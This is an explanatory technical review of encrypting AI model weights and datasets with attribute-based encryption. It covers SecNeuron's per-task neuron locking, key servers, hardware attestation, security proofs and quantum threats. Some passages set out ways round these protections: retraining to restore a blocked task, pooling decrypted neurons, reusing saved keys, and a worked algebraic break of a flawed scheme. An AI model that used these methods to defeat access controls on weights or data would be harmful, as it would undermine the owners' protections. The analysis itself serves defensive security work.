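1. Run sample data for each task t through the model and record each neuron's average activation, I(t, n).
2. Score each neuron for each task as I(t, n) − λ · max I(t′, n), where the maximum is over all the other tasks t′ and λ is a penalty chosen by the developer.
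3. For each task, select neurons from the highest score downwards until their scores reach a chosen fraction of the total.
4. Group the neurons by exactly which tasks selected them, and encrypt each group with its own AES key.
5. Encrypt the secret value behind each AES key with CP-ABE.

With λ = 1, a neuron that averages 0.9 on health texts and 0.2 on code scores 0.7 for health. One that averages 0.8 on health texts and 0.7 on code scores only 0.1. With this penalty, neurons score higher if the developer can remove them without much harm to other tasks.

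Some neurons still end up on several lists. If the health and code tasks share a group of neurons, the group's policy joins the two tasks' rules with OR, so a customer with either task can decrypt it. Five tasks can produce up to 32 groups, including one for neurons that no task selected, which every customer with at least one task can decrypt.

The customer's software opens the headers it can, decrypts the corresponding neurons and removes the rest. It can find the right key for a neuron by trying each one, because a wrong key turns the weights into random-looking numbers that are easy to recognise. This check was correct in every case Wang and colleagues tested. Alternatively, the developer can supply a list of which key each neuron uses.

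Wang and colleagues measured the costs on OPT-6.7B, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, using five tasks.

| | First delivery | New permission | Re-encrypting and resending the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's computing time | 136.65 seconds | 0.006 seconds | 136.41 seconds |
| Data sent | 6.4 GB + 8.9 KB | 694 bytes | 6.4 GB |

CP-ABE accounts for the extra 8.9 KB and for 0.12 seconds of the encryption time. To change a customer's permissions, the developer sends a new attribute key of 694 bytes. The customer must still decrypt the model again, which takes 167 seconds by trial or 45 seconds with the list, which adds 513 KB. Sending only a key therefore mostly reduces the developer's work and the amount downloaded.

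### How much ability remains in blocked tasks

According to the paper's abstract, SecNeuron keeps accuracy on unauthorised tasks below 25% and reduces accuracy on authorised tasks by no more than 2%. Results for a larger model, Gemma-2-27b, are weaker. The table gives its accuracy in per cent, with blocked tasks in brackets.

| Blocked tasks | Health | Email | Code | Maths | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
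| None | 54 | 63 | 82 | 86 | 60 |
| Health | (28) | 63 | 81 | 87 | 61 |
| Health, email and code | (22) | (29) | (37) | 83 | 56 |
| Health and maths | (27) | 61 | 78 | (47) | 59 |
| Health and code | (28) | 60 | (51) | 85 | 59 |

Only one of the eight blocked results is below 25%. The body of the paper makes the weaker claim that accuracy either falls by more than 40% or ends up below 25%. The code result in the last row doesn't meet even this claim, because accuracy falls from 82% to 51%, or by about 38%. Some authorised tasks also lose more accuracy than the abstract suggests. For example, accuracy on stories falls by four percentage points when the developer blocks health, email and code.

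Accuracy here means the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model predicts correctly, given the text so far. A model can predict many brackets and repeated names in code without being able to write a program, so an accuracy of 51% doesn't mean it can do half of all coding tasks. In one example, Gemma-2-27b with code blocked produced nothing usable when asked for a program that could serve as ransomware. On a dataset of malicious code, blocking reduced accuracy from 59% to 15%. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the restricted models could write programs that run correctly, which would better measure the remaining risk.

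SecNeuron also made training data harder to extract. Wang and colleagues allowed storytelling with OPT-6.7B but blocked email tasks, then tried to recover personal information from the training emails. The success rate of these attempts fell from about 30% to below 5%. A customer with no permissions scored 0% on every task.

### Shared neurons, old keys and retraining

Collusion resistance prevents customers from combining their attribute keys, but not from sharing neurons they have already decrypted. A hospital with the health task and a software company with the code task could together assemble a model that does both, and a group whose permissions together cover every task could rebuild the original. Wang and colleagues exclude this from their threat model and suggest that developers forbid such combinations in the access policy or use protected hardware.

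The 694-byte message can add a task but can't reliably remove one. A customer who loses a permission still has the old attribute key, the AES keys and perhaps the decrypted neurons, and the encrypted model hasn't changed. One of the paper's examples is a household device that disables some tasks when it switches to child mode. Disabling tasks this way works if the manufacturer controls the device and deletes the old keys, but not against an owner who has saved them.

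Retraining may be an even easier way around the restriction. Blocking one task removes only about 12% of the feed-forward neurons, and the customer can train the rest on public examples of the blocked task. Wang and colleagues didn't test this. They argue that recovering a blocked task would require searching through 2^128 keys, but that search is only for recovering the original neurons, which someone who retrains the model doesn't need. Until researchers test retraining, the accuracy results apply only to customers who use the restricted model as supplied.

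The description of the encryption also needs correcting before anyone relies on it. The pseudocode generates a 64-bit AES key, while the evaluation assumes 128 bits. AES has no 64-bit version, so the 64 may be a mistake. If the keys do contain only 64 random bits, a well-funded attacker could try every possible key.

A second problem is how SecNeuron sets the counter in AES counter mode, which XORs the data with a stream of bits that depends on the key and the counter. The pseudocode starts the counter at the neuron's number. Unless the software adds a separate random value for each neuron, neurons in the same group would use overlapping parts of the stream. An attacker could then XOR their ciphertexts to cancel the stream and learn how the weights differ.

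The number of tasks is also limited, because each needs some neurons of its own. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 15% of the neurons are enough to control a task, so at most six such sets would fit without overlapping. They advise against separating similar tasks, such as writing Python and writing Java. SecNeuron is more promising for licensing a model to cooperative customers than for keeping dangerous abilities from customers determined to get them.

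### Datasets and joint training

There is little published evidence on using CP-ABE for stored training datasets. *Data Querying with Ciphertext Policy Attribute Based Encryption* (2022) applies CP-ABE to a related problem, querying encrypted data. However, a training run has to read whole partitions instead of picking out a few records.

Researchers have done more on joint training, in which several organisations improve a shared model. In *LATTEO* (2025), a participant encrypts its model weights with a symmetric key, encrypts that key under a policy such as "Aggregation AND Microsoft", signs the request and sends everything to the program that combines the participants' updates. *Auditable Homomorphic-based Decentralized Collaborative AI with Attribute-based Differential Privacy* (2024) also protects a session key with a CP-ABE policy. Both use the same arrangement as a header beside an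 artifact, but they protect messages in transit during training rather than an archive that must stay secure for years.

A program that trains on all the partitions of an encrypted dataset needs a key that satisfies every partition's policy, so the machine that runs it becomes an attractive target. Training software also shuffles records from different sources into new files, which don't keep the original headers. If one source requires a medical clearance and another a licence, a file that mixes them should require both, and the software has to write that stricter policy itself.

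The finished model needs a suitable policy too, because attackers can recover training data from a model, as the tests on OPT-6.7B showed. If a company restricts access to a set of emails but gives everyone the weights trained on them, some of the emails' contents may leak through the model.

### A key server that checks every request

The main alternative to a policy in the ciphertext is a server that evaluates the policy whenever someone asks for a key. CryptoTensors can work this way. It encrypts each tensor with its own data key and wraps all the data keys with one master key. The file's index contains the access rules, written in Rego, the language of a widely used policy engine called Open Policy Agent. Loading a file takes four steps:

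1. The loading software checks the owner's signature on the index.
2. It evaluates a local rule, such as whether this machine is an approved one.
3. It sends the index and information about the machine to a key server.
4. The server checks the signature and a second rule, then returns the master key.

A server can apply rules that CP-ABE can't express, because the server can check the circumstances of each request. It can allow access only during working hours, limit Cass to three checkpoints a day, or wait until a colleague approves. A server can therefore enforce Anthropic's rule that a second employee must approve access to weights. It also makes it easier to follow Google DeepMind's advice to give people access only while they need it.

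CryptoTensors can't give a user only some of the encrypted tensors in a file, because the server releases the master key for the whole file even though each tensor has its own data key. A user who controls the machine can alter the loading software to skip the local rule, so only the server's rule is binding. After the first approval, that user can also save the master key and open the same file again without further approval. Zhu and colleagues assume that the key server is trustworthy and leave its integration to future work, so their experiments measure the encryption but not the access control.

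Encryption added about a quarter of a kilobyte per tensor. It increased the loading time of Qwen3-32B from 21 to 108 seconds in the Transformers library, and from 8 to 112 seconds in vLLM, software for running models efficiently. Once loaded, the model generated text nearly as fast as without encryption. Most of the extra loading time comes from copying the data in memory, not from decrypting it, so a CP-ABE version built on the same software would also load slowly. An owner could make one by replacing the wrapped data keys in the index with CP-ABE headers, which would also allow different policies for different tensors.

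| | CP-ABE header | Key server |
|---|---|---|
| What the company can log | Downloads from its own storage | Every release of a key |
| How it refuses a former reader | It replaces headers or data keys | It rejects the next request |
| What happens if the service fails | Existing readers can still decrypt | Nobody can obtain another key |
| What the rule can use | Certified attributes | Anything the server can check at the time |
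| Most dangerous secret | The master secret key, needed to issue keys | The key that unwraps data keys, needed for every request |

Theft of either secret in the last row would expose every file it protects, but the key server's secret is used far more often. A key authority for a few hundred engineers might issue several keys a week and could stay offline in between, while a key server has to answer requests all day. An attacker who takes over the server may not need to copy its key, because they can approve their own requests. Storing the key in tamper-resistant hardware prevents copying, but the hardware still unwraps data keys for whoever controls the server.

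Ladd and colleagues argue that a key authority needs no more trust than a server that enforces access rules. That is reasonable for Cloudflare, whose authority is part of a service that already secures its internal network. Their main objection to a server is the delay, which matters when millions of people are waiting for web pages but hardly matters to an engineer about to spend minutes loading a checkpoint. Her employer benefits more from the server's log and its ability to refuse access immediately than from the time it would save by not using one.

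### Releasing keys only to approved hardware

A key server has little control over what people do with the keys it releases. Attestation addresses this by giving keys to approved software instead of people. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's administrators can't read. Key release usually works like this:

1. The processor computes a hash of the software running in the protected area.
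2. The software generates a key pair, and the processor signs a report containing the hash, the public key and a fresh number from the server.
3. The server checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the hash with its list of approved software.
4. The server encrypts the data key with the public key from the report, so that only the protected area can read it.

CryptoTensors allows its rules to check such reports. If the approved software answers questions but has no command for exporting weights, Cass can use the model without having its data key. The company then has to trust the chip maker. It also has to examine the approved software carefully for flaws, because attestation shows only which program is running.

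A company can combine attestation with CP-ABE by issuing an attribute key for "inference-server" only to protected areas that pass attestation. The servers could then open models during a network failure. But the authority checks the software only when it issues the key. If researchers find a flaw in that software a month later, a key server can immediately refuse requests from the old version, while the attribute key will still open every header whose policy it satisfies.

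### Weights in memory

CP-ABE, quorums and key servers all control who can decrypt a file, but none of them protects the weights after decryption. CryptoTensors keeps decrypted tensors in memory for reuse. Loading a 300 MiB tensor briefly takes nearly 900 MiB because the software makes several copies. The accelerator, the chip that runs the model, used the same amount of memory for encrypted and ordinary files because it receives unencrypted weights in both cases. An attacker who controls an unprotected machine can copy the decrypted weights from its memory.

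Computing directly on encrypted weights would avoid this exposure, but it is far too slow. Zhu and colleagues cite work in which a model of about 100 million parameters took several minutes for one forward pass, which produces a single token. Large models have thousands of times as many parameters. Trusted execution environments are much faster, and Wang and colleagues suggest running SecNeuron's partly decrypted models inside them. This would also make it harder for a customer to collect the whole model by obtaining one permission after another.

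Encryption at rest therefore protects a model least when it is in daily use. If a company runs one model on 1,000 machines, every machine holds a decrypted copy in memory, however strict the policy in the encrypted file's header. Encryption is much more valuable for the hundreds of older checkpoints and backups that nobody has opened for months.

Software should decrypt weights straight into memory, as CryptoTensors does, because a temporary decrypted file can stay on disk long after the program has finished. Operators also need to watch for swap files, where the operating system moves data when memory runs short, and crash reports that include the contents of memory, because either can leave decrypted weights on disk.

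## How far the encryption can be trusted: proofs, broken schemes and quantum computers

A company may keep old checkpoints and backups for ten years or more, and their headers have to withstand every attack invented in that time. Security proofs give some assurance, but they rest on different assumptions, and several published schemes have been broken. Every pairing-based scheme would also fail against a large quantum computer.

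### What a security proof shows

Every security proof for a CP-ABE scheme is conditional. It shows that anyone who could win the security game could also solve a particular mathematical problem. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out that the difficulty of that problem remains an open question.

Bethencourt and colleagues proved their 2007 scheme secure in the generic group model, where the attacker sees each group element only as a random label. To combine two elements or apply the pairing, the attacker sends their labels to a referee, who returns the label of the result. After q requests, the attacker's advantage is at most around q²/p, where p is the order of the group. If p is near 2^256, 2^100 requests give an advantage of at most about 2^200/2^256 = 2^−56.

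The proof rules out all attacks that would work on every group, but not attacks on a particular curve, where the attacker can also compute with the points' coordinates. In 2016, for example, Kim and Barbulescu published a faster way to compute discrete logarithms in the finite fields that contain many pairings' outputs. Estimates of the work needed to break one popular family of curves fell from 2^128 steps to around 2^100. The 2007 proof was still correct, but anyone who had used the scheme with those curves had less protection than they expected.

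Waters's 2011 proof relies on the hardness of a specific problem, not on an idealised group. The problem is to recognise a value that depends on a^(q+1), where a is a secret number, given a list of group elements whose exponents involve other powers of a. Longer policies need a longer list, and therefore a stronger assumption.

The proof describes a program that uses a successful attacker to solve this problem. The program has to answer the attacker's key requests without the master secret key, because it sets α = α′ + a^(q+1) and has only α′. It builds each key's exponent t from a vector w, which comes from linear secret sharing. The first entry of w is −1, and its product with every row the attacker's attributes match is 0. The −1 cancels the unknown a^(q+1) in K, and the zeros cancel the unknown parts of each Kₓ. If the attributes satisfied the policy, no such w would exist and the program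 could not make the key.

For this to work, the program must build the challenge policy into the elements hₓ. The proof therefore gives only selective security, in which the attacker names the policy before seeing the public key. The program could instead guess the policy, but the guarantee then weakens as the number of possible policies grows. Twenty attributes allow about a million AND policies, which reduces the proven security by 20 bits. With 100 attributes, the guarantee is worthless. Nobody is known to have exploited this gap in Waters's construction.

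An adaptively secure scheme withstands an attacker who can choose the policy at any time. The usual proofs for pairing schemes replace real keys, one by one, with fakes that look genuine but fail on the challenge header. Brakerski and Medina show that any proof that treats the attacker as a black box needs something similar, so it can work only if nobody can check a key and be certain that it decrypts consistently. In Waters's construction, Cass can make that check with a few pairings. The check is useful when several servers issue her key, but by Brakerski and Medina's result it rules out a black-box proof of adaptive security.

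### Faster schemes with stronger proofs

Agrawal and Chase published FAME in 2017. It is adaptively secure under a standard assumption whose size does not depend on the policy, and it accepts any attribute names. Decryption takes six pairings, regardless of how many attributes the reader uses. FABEO, which Riepel and Wee published in 2022, needs three. They found it faster than the 2007 scheme, FAME and another scheme from 2017, but their security proof again relies on the generic group model.

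FABEO's proof is stronger in one respect, because it directly covers many challenge headers. Most proofs cover only one, while a real thief may have thousands. The usual way to extend a single-header proof to 10,000 headers multiplies the attacker's maximum advantage by 10,000, a loss of about 13 bits of security that FABEO's proof avoids.

In the table, k is the number of policy rows a reader uses.

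| Scheme | When the attacker may choose the policy | What the proof assumes | Pairings to decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bethencourt and colleagues, 2007 | At any time | A generic group | 2k + 1 |
| Waters, 2011 | Before seeing the public key | A hard problem that grows with the policy | 2k + 1 |
| FAME, 2017 | At any time | A standard problem of fixed size | 6 |
| FABEO, 2022 | At any time, for many headers | A generic group | 3 |

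Apart from Waters's main construction, these schemes also need a hash function that behaves as if it were perfectly random.

Cloudflare's library implements a variant of a 2020 scheme by Tomida, Kawahara and Nishimaki. The original is adaptively secure under a standard assumption and supports NOT in policies. The variant also resists attackers who can have other ciphertexts decrypted. More recent research has mostly added functions to these designs. For example, a 2025 scheme adds revocation to FABEO. For a checkpoint that takes minutes to load, the standard assumptions behind FAME and the 2020 scheme matter more than FABEO's speed, because computing three pairings instead of six saves only a few milliseconds.

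### Broken schemes

Designers have published many variants of attribute-based encryption, and some of them are insecure. In *A Bunch of Broken Schemes*, Venema and Alpár (2020) broke eleven, two with a single authority and nine with several. Designers of the multi-authority schemes commonly made mistakes when converting a single-authority scheme into one with several authorities. One of the broken schemes, DAC-MACS, was highly cited and had appeared in a respected security journal.

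Venema and Alpár find attacks with linear algebra. Pairing parts of a key with parts of a header multiplies their hidden exponents, and a reader can then add and subtract the products. The scheme is broken if someone whose attributes don't satisfy the policy can combine the products to get αs, the exponent of the mask.

Suppose that a designer extends Waters's construction and, for some new function, adds the harmless-looking value g^(as) to the header. Any key holder can now compute

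s·(α + at) − as·t = αs

with two pairings and no attributes. In the toy system, where a = 1, s = 5 and α = 11, Ada's key has t = 3. She gets 5·14 = 70, which reduces to 2, and subtracts 5·3 = 15. The result is −13, or 4 modulo 17, the exponent of the mask. One extra group element has made the policy meaningless.

Researchers then turned three published attacks into working programs, which Kudelski Security's *Practical attacks against attribute based encryption* (2021) describes. According to the talk's abstract on InfoconDB, they succeeded against the versions of three schemes in Charm, the prototyping library:

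- In DAC-MACS, a single user can decrypt files whose policies she does not satisfy, without any help.
- In a multi-authority scheme known as YJ14, an attacker who corrupts one authority can decrypt files.
- In YCT14, two users can pool what they have to obtain a decryption key.

YCT14, a scheme for small connected devices, avoids pairings to save computing time. In 2019, Herranz showed that it and several other schemes built only on ordinary elliptic-curve operations were insecure. Owners therefore have reason to be suspicious of any CP-ABE scheme said to need neither pairings nor lattices.

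Researchers keep finding new breaks. Prantl (2024) found that users of a decentralised scheme could decrypt data without the required attributes, and proposed a repair. Le, Le and Trinh (2025) published more attacks in *Several Attacks on Attribute-Based Encryption Schemes*. De la Piedra, Venema and Alpár call secure schemes notoriously hard to design, and built ACABELLA, a tool that uses linear algebra to help designers analyse their schemes.

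Publication and citations are therefore weak evidence that a scheme is secure. Variants that add revocation, collaboration or a blockchain need particular caution, because each new function changes the algebra. An owner is safer with a well-studied scheme such as FAME, and can often add functions without changing the scheme, for instance by splitting the data key between a header and a quorum.

### A one-line mistake in working code

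A sound scheme can still fail because of a bug in the software. *AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, July 2026) reported seven bugs that AI tools had found in CIRCL, the open-source library that contains Cloudflare's CP-ABE code. One of them, a one-line mistake in how the code made the shares for an AND gate, completely broke access control in CP-ABE. Cloudflare has fixed this bug, the only one of the seven it rated critical.

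A mistake in one line of code could defeat the example policy. Its shares are s + r for weights-engineer and −r for each of the other two attributes. If a faulty program always set r to 0, the weights-engineer share would be s, and Ada could open the checkpoint alone. Cass would not notice the fault, because her shares would still add up to s. Developers therefore need to test both that qualified keys work and that unqualified keys fail.

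CP-ABE makes its shares during encryption, so fixing this kind of bug protects only new headers. The owner also has to remake every header the faulty version produced, and copies somebody has already taken stay weak.

### Why a quantum computer would break pairings

Pairing-based schemes are secure only if recovering x from g^x is hard. Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, lets a quantum computer recover x efficiently by turning the problem into a search for a repeating pattern.

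Suppose h = g^5 in the 17-element group and an attacker wants to find the exponent 5. The value g^u · h^v equals g^(u+5v), so it stays the same when u goes up by 5 and v goes down by 1, and this pattern reveals the exponent. An ordinary computer has to try many values to find a repetition, which takes about 2^128 steps in a group of 2^256 elements. A quantum computer can process all the inputs in one combined state and use interference to extract the pattern.

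The attacker needs to do this only once to break Waters's construction. The public key contains e(g, g)^α, from which the algorithm computes α. That gives the attacker g^α, the master secret key, which opens every header. Pairing-based registered ABE has no authority holding a master key that could be stolen, but its public setup string also contains e(g, g)^α.

A bigger curve would hold off quantum computers only for a while, because doubling the length of the exponents multiplies a quantum computer's work by only about eight, whereas it squares the work for an ordinary computer.

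Nobody is known to have a quantum computer large enough to run this attack on real keys. But Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the US National Security Agency (NSA) as warning that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later. A thief who has copied a checkpoint and its header can keep both until the header becomes breakable, whatever the owners do to their own copies.

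This matters more the longer an artifact must stay secret. If a dataset of medical records must stay private for 30 years and the company needs three years to replace its encryption, a quantum computer that arrives within the next 33 years could expose records encrypted just before the change. Ordinary model weights lose their commercial value much sooner, because newer models overtake them, but the weights of models with dangerous abilities may need protection for longer.

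### The December 2026 disclosures

Pairings might also fail without a quantum computer. On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, and mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

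The two companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They also said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods, so it is unclear from the announcement whether pairings are affected.

Outside experts have tried to work out which algorithms are involved. Valsorda's *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) infers from the NSA's wording that widely used 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Valsorda takes the NSA's preference for the larger curve and RSA keys as a clue, but Hurst is less confident because the agency's older guidance already preferred them. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who heard from a source he considers reliable that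 P-256 was broken, but did not know the details. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, was briefed on the discovery. In a post that Tsai quotes, he advises people to assume that it concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

CP-ABE doesn't use P-256, which has no efficient pairing, but its pairings are also built on elliptic curves. An attack that computes discrete logarithms on any elliptic curve would break CP-ABE, as Shor's algorithm would. An attack that exploits a peculiarity of P-256, or that needs many signatures from the same key, might not affect it. Until the companies publish more, an owner who encrypts valuable files should plan for the possibility that pairing-based headers fail well before quantum computers arrive.

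### Which parts would survive

The CP-ABE header is the weakest part of an encrypted artifact in this respect.

| Part | Against a large quantum computer |
|---|---|
| The artifact, encrypted with AES-256 | Survives |
| Shamir shares that members store offline | Survive |
| Shamir shares encrypted under ordinary public keys | Fail |
| Threshold ElGamal decryption | Fails |
| A CP-ABE header built on pairings | Fails |

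AES-256 remains secure against quantum computers because Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum method for searching keys, still needs about 2^128 steps, one after another. AI-assisted research has not changed this so far. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) presented a new attack on AES, but only on versions with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher. Shamir's scheme also remains secure because its secrecy does not depend on limits to an attacker's computing power.

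These differences suggest a way to protect artifacts today. NIST has standardised ML-KEM, a post-quantum method of sending someone a secret key. An owner can combine it with CP-ABE as follows:

1. Split the data key k into k1 and k2 with XOR.
2. Put k1 in an ordinary CP-ABE header.
3. Encrypt k2 under an ML-KEM public key whose private key is on every authorised staff machine.

Cass recovers both parts and opens the checkpoint. A new engineer gets the staff key along with her attribute key, so she can open old files. An outsider who copied everything and later breaks the pairing recovers only k1.

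The staff key does not enforce the policy, so if pairings fail, anyone who ever had that key can open any file they copied, whatever their attributes. The company can limit this by using a separate ML-KEM key for each project, or by splitting k2 among a quorum whose members receive their shares encrypted using ML-KEM. Either way, a failure of pairings would expose the files to some insiders instead of to everybody.

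### Attribute-based encryption from lattices

To enforce the policy itself against quantum computers, an owner would need attribute-based encryption built on different mathematics, and lattices are the main candidate. Most lattice schemes rely on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations whose answers contain small errors. For example, if the secret is 5 and the arithmetic is modulo 17, multiplying the secret by 3 gives 15, and an error of 1 means the attacker sees 16. Multiplying it by 7 gives 35, which is 1 modulo 17, and an error of −1 means the attacker sees 0. An attacker could easily find one secret number by trial, but real schemes hide hundreds at once, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them, even with a quantum computer.

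Boneh and colleagues published a method in 2014 that bases access control on LWE. The header contains a noisy vector for each attribute x, close to s(A + xG), where s is secret, A and G are public matrices, and x is 0 or 1. Anyone can add and multiply these vectors to get a vector for the result of a policy f, close to s(A_f + f(x)G). If f(x) is 0, which here means access is allowed, the term with G disappears and the reader's key can remove the mask. Each multiplication increases the noise, so complicated policies need larger numbers throughout. The original method gives key-policy encryption, in which the reader's key contains the policy.

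Lattice-based ABE is far from ready for use. Stracovsky and colleagues wrote that all the lattice schemes they compared depend on this 2014 evaluation method and that, to their knowledge, nobody had implemented it successfully. In at least one experiment, described in 2017, Dai, Doröz and colleagues ran a proof of concept for key-policy encryption on graphics processors. It is much less mature than the maintained libraries for pairings.

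The assumptions are also newer. Stracovsky and colleagues list five registered schemes built on lattices, none with a proof of adaptive security. Two rely on succinct LWE, the assumption that LWE stays hard when the attacker also gets a particular kind of hint. The 2026 CP-ABE scheme with constant-size headers relies on it too. The other three registered schemes rely on evasive LWE. Roughly, this is the assumption that if certain noisy values look random, they still look random to an attacker who gets short vectors linking them. Stracovsky and colleagues call it non-falsifiable, meaning that no simple game with a checkable winner could settle whether it is true.

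Cryptographers have constructed counterexamples to several versions of evasive LWE, and others have narrowed the assumption to exclude them. The counterexamples don't automatically break the encryption schemes, but they make a proof based on evasive LWE much less reassuring than one based on plain LWE. The lack of adaptive security proofs is less worrying, because Brakerski and Medina explain why some lattice schemes cannot have such a proof and note that nobody knows of an adaptive attack on those schemes.

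On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some structured lattices, whose regular patterns make encryption faster. ML-KEM uses lattices of this type. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the cryptographers' group CIRG, found that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the NIST standards, vastly more computation than older attacks need. The group recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography and combining schemes that have different mathematical foundations. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) notes that the attack is separate from the discoveries the companies have kept private.

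The lattice attack could matter more for attribute-based encryption (ABE) than for ML-KEM. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the attack becomes efficient only when the structure's size, called its degree, is extremely large. The standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. ABE schemes on structured lattices may need larger degrees to leave room for growing errors, so their designers should estimate how much computation the attack would take with their own settings. Unstructured lattices avoid the problem, but they would make ABE, which is already slow, even slower. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence in their favour.

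### Standards

The European standards body ETSI published two specifications for attribute-based encryption in 2018. TS 103 532 covers access control and includes both ciphertext-policy and key-policy schemes. TS 103 458 applies the encryption to personal data on connected devices, wireless networks, and cloud and mobile services. The specifications help products work together, but the pairing-based schemes they cover remain vulnerable to quantum computers.

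NIST has no standard for attribute-based encryption. Hu's 2023 NIST report is an overview of the technique, and NIST replaced the first version with an update three months later. The agency's post-quantum standards cover sending keys and signing data, but they don't include a way to write a policy into a ciphertext.

Valsorda explains that the NSA's guidelines for US national security systems allow only two general-purpose public-key algorithms, ML-KEM and the signature method ML-DSA, and only at their largest sizes. A developer storing weights for such a system would therefore need an approved method to protect the data key and could use CP-ABE at most as an additional layer.
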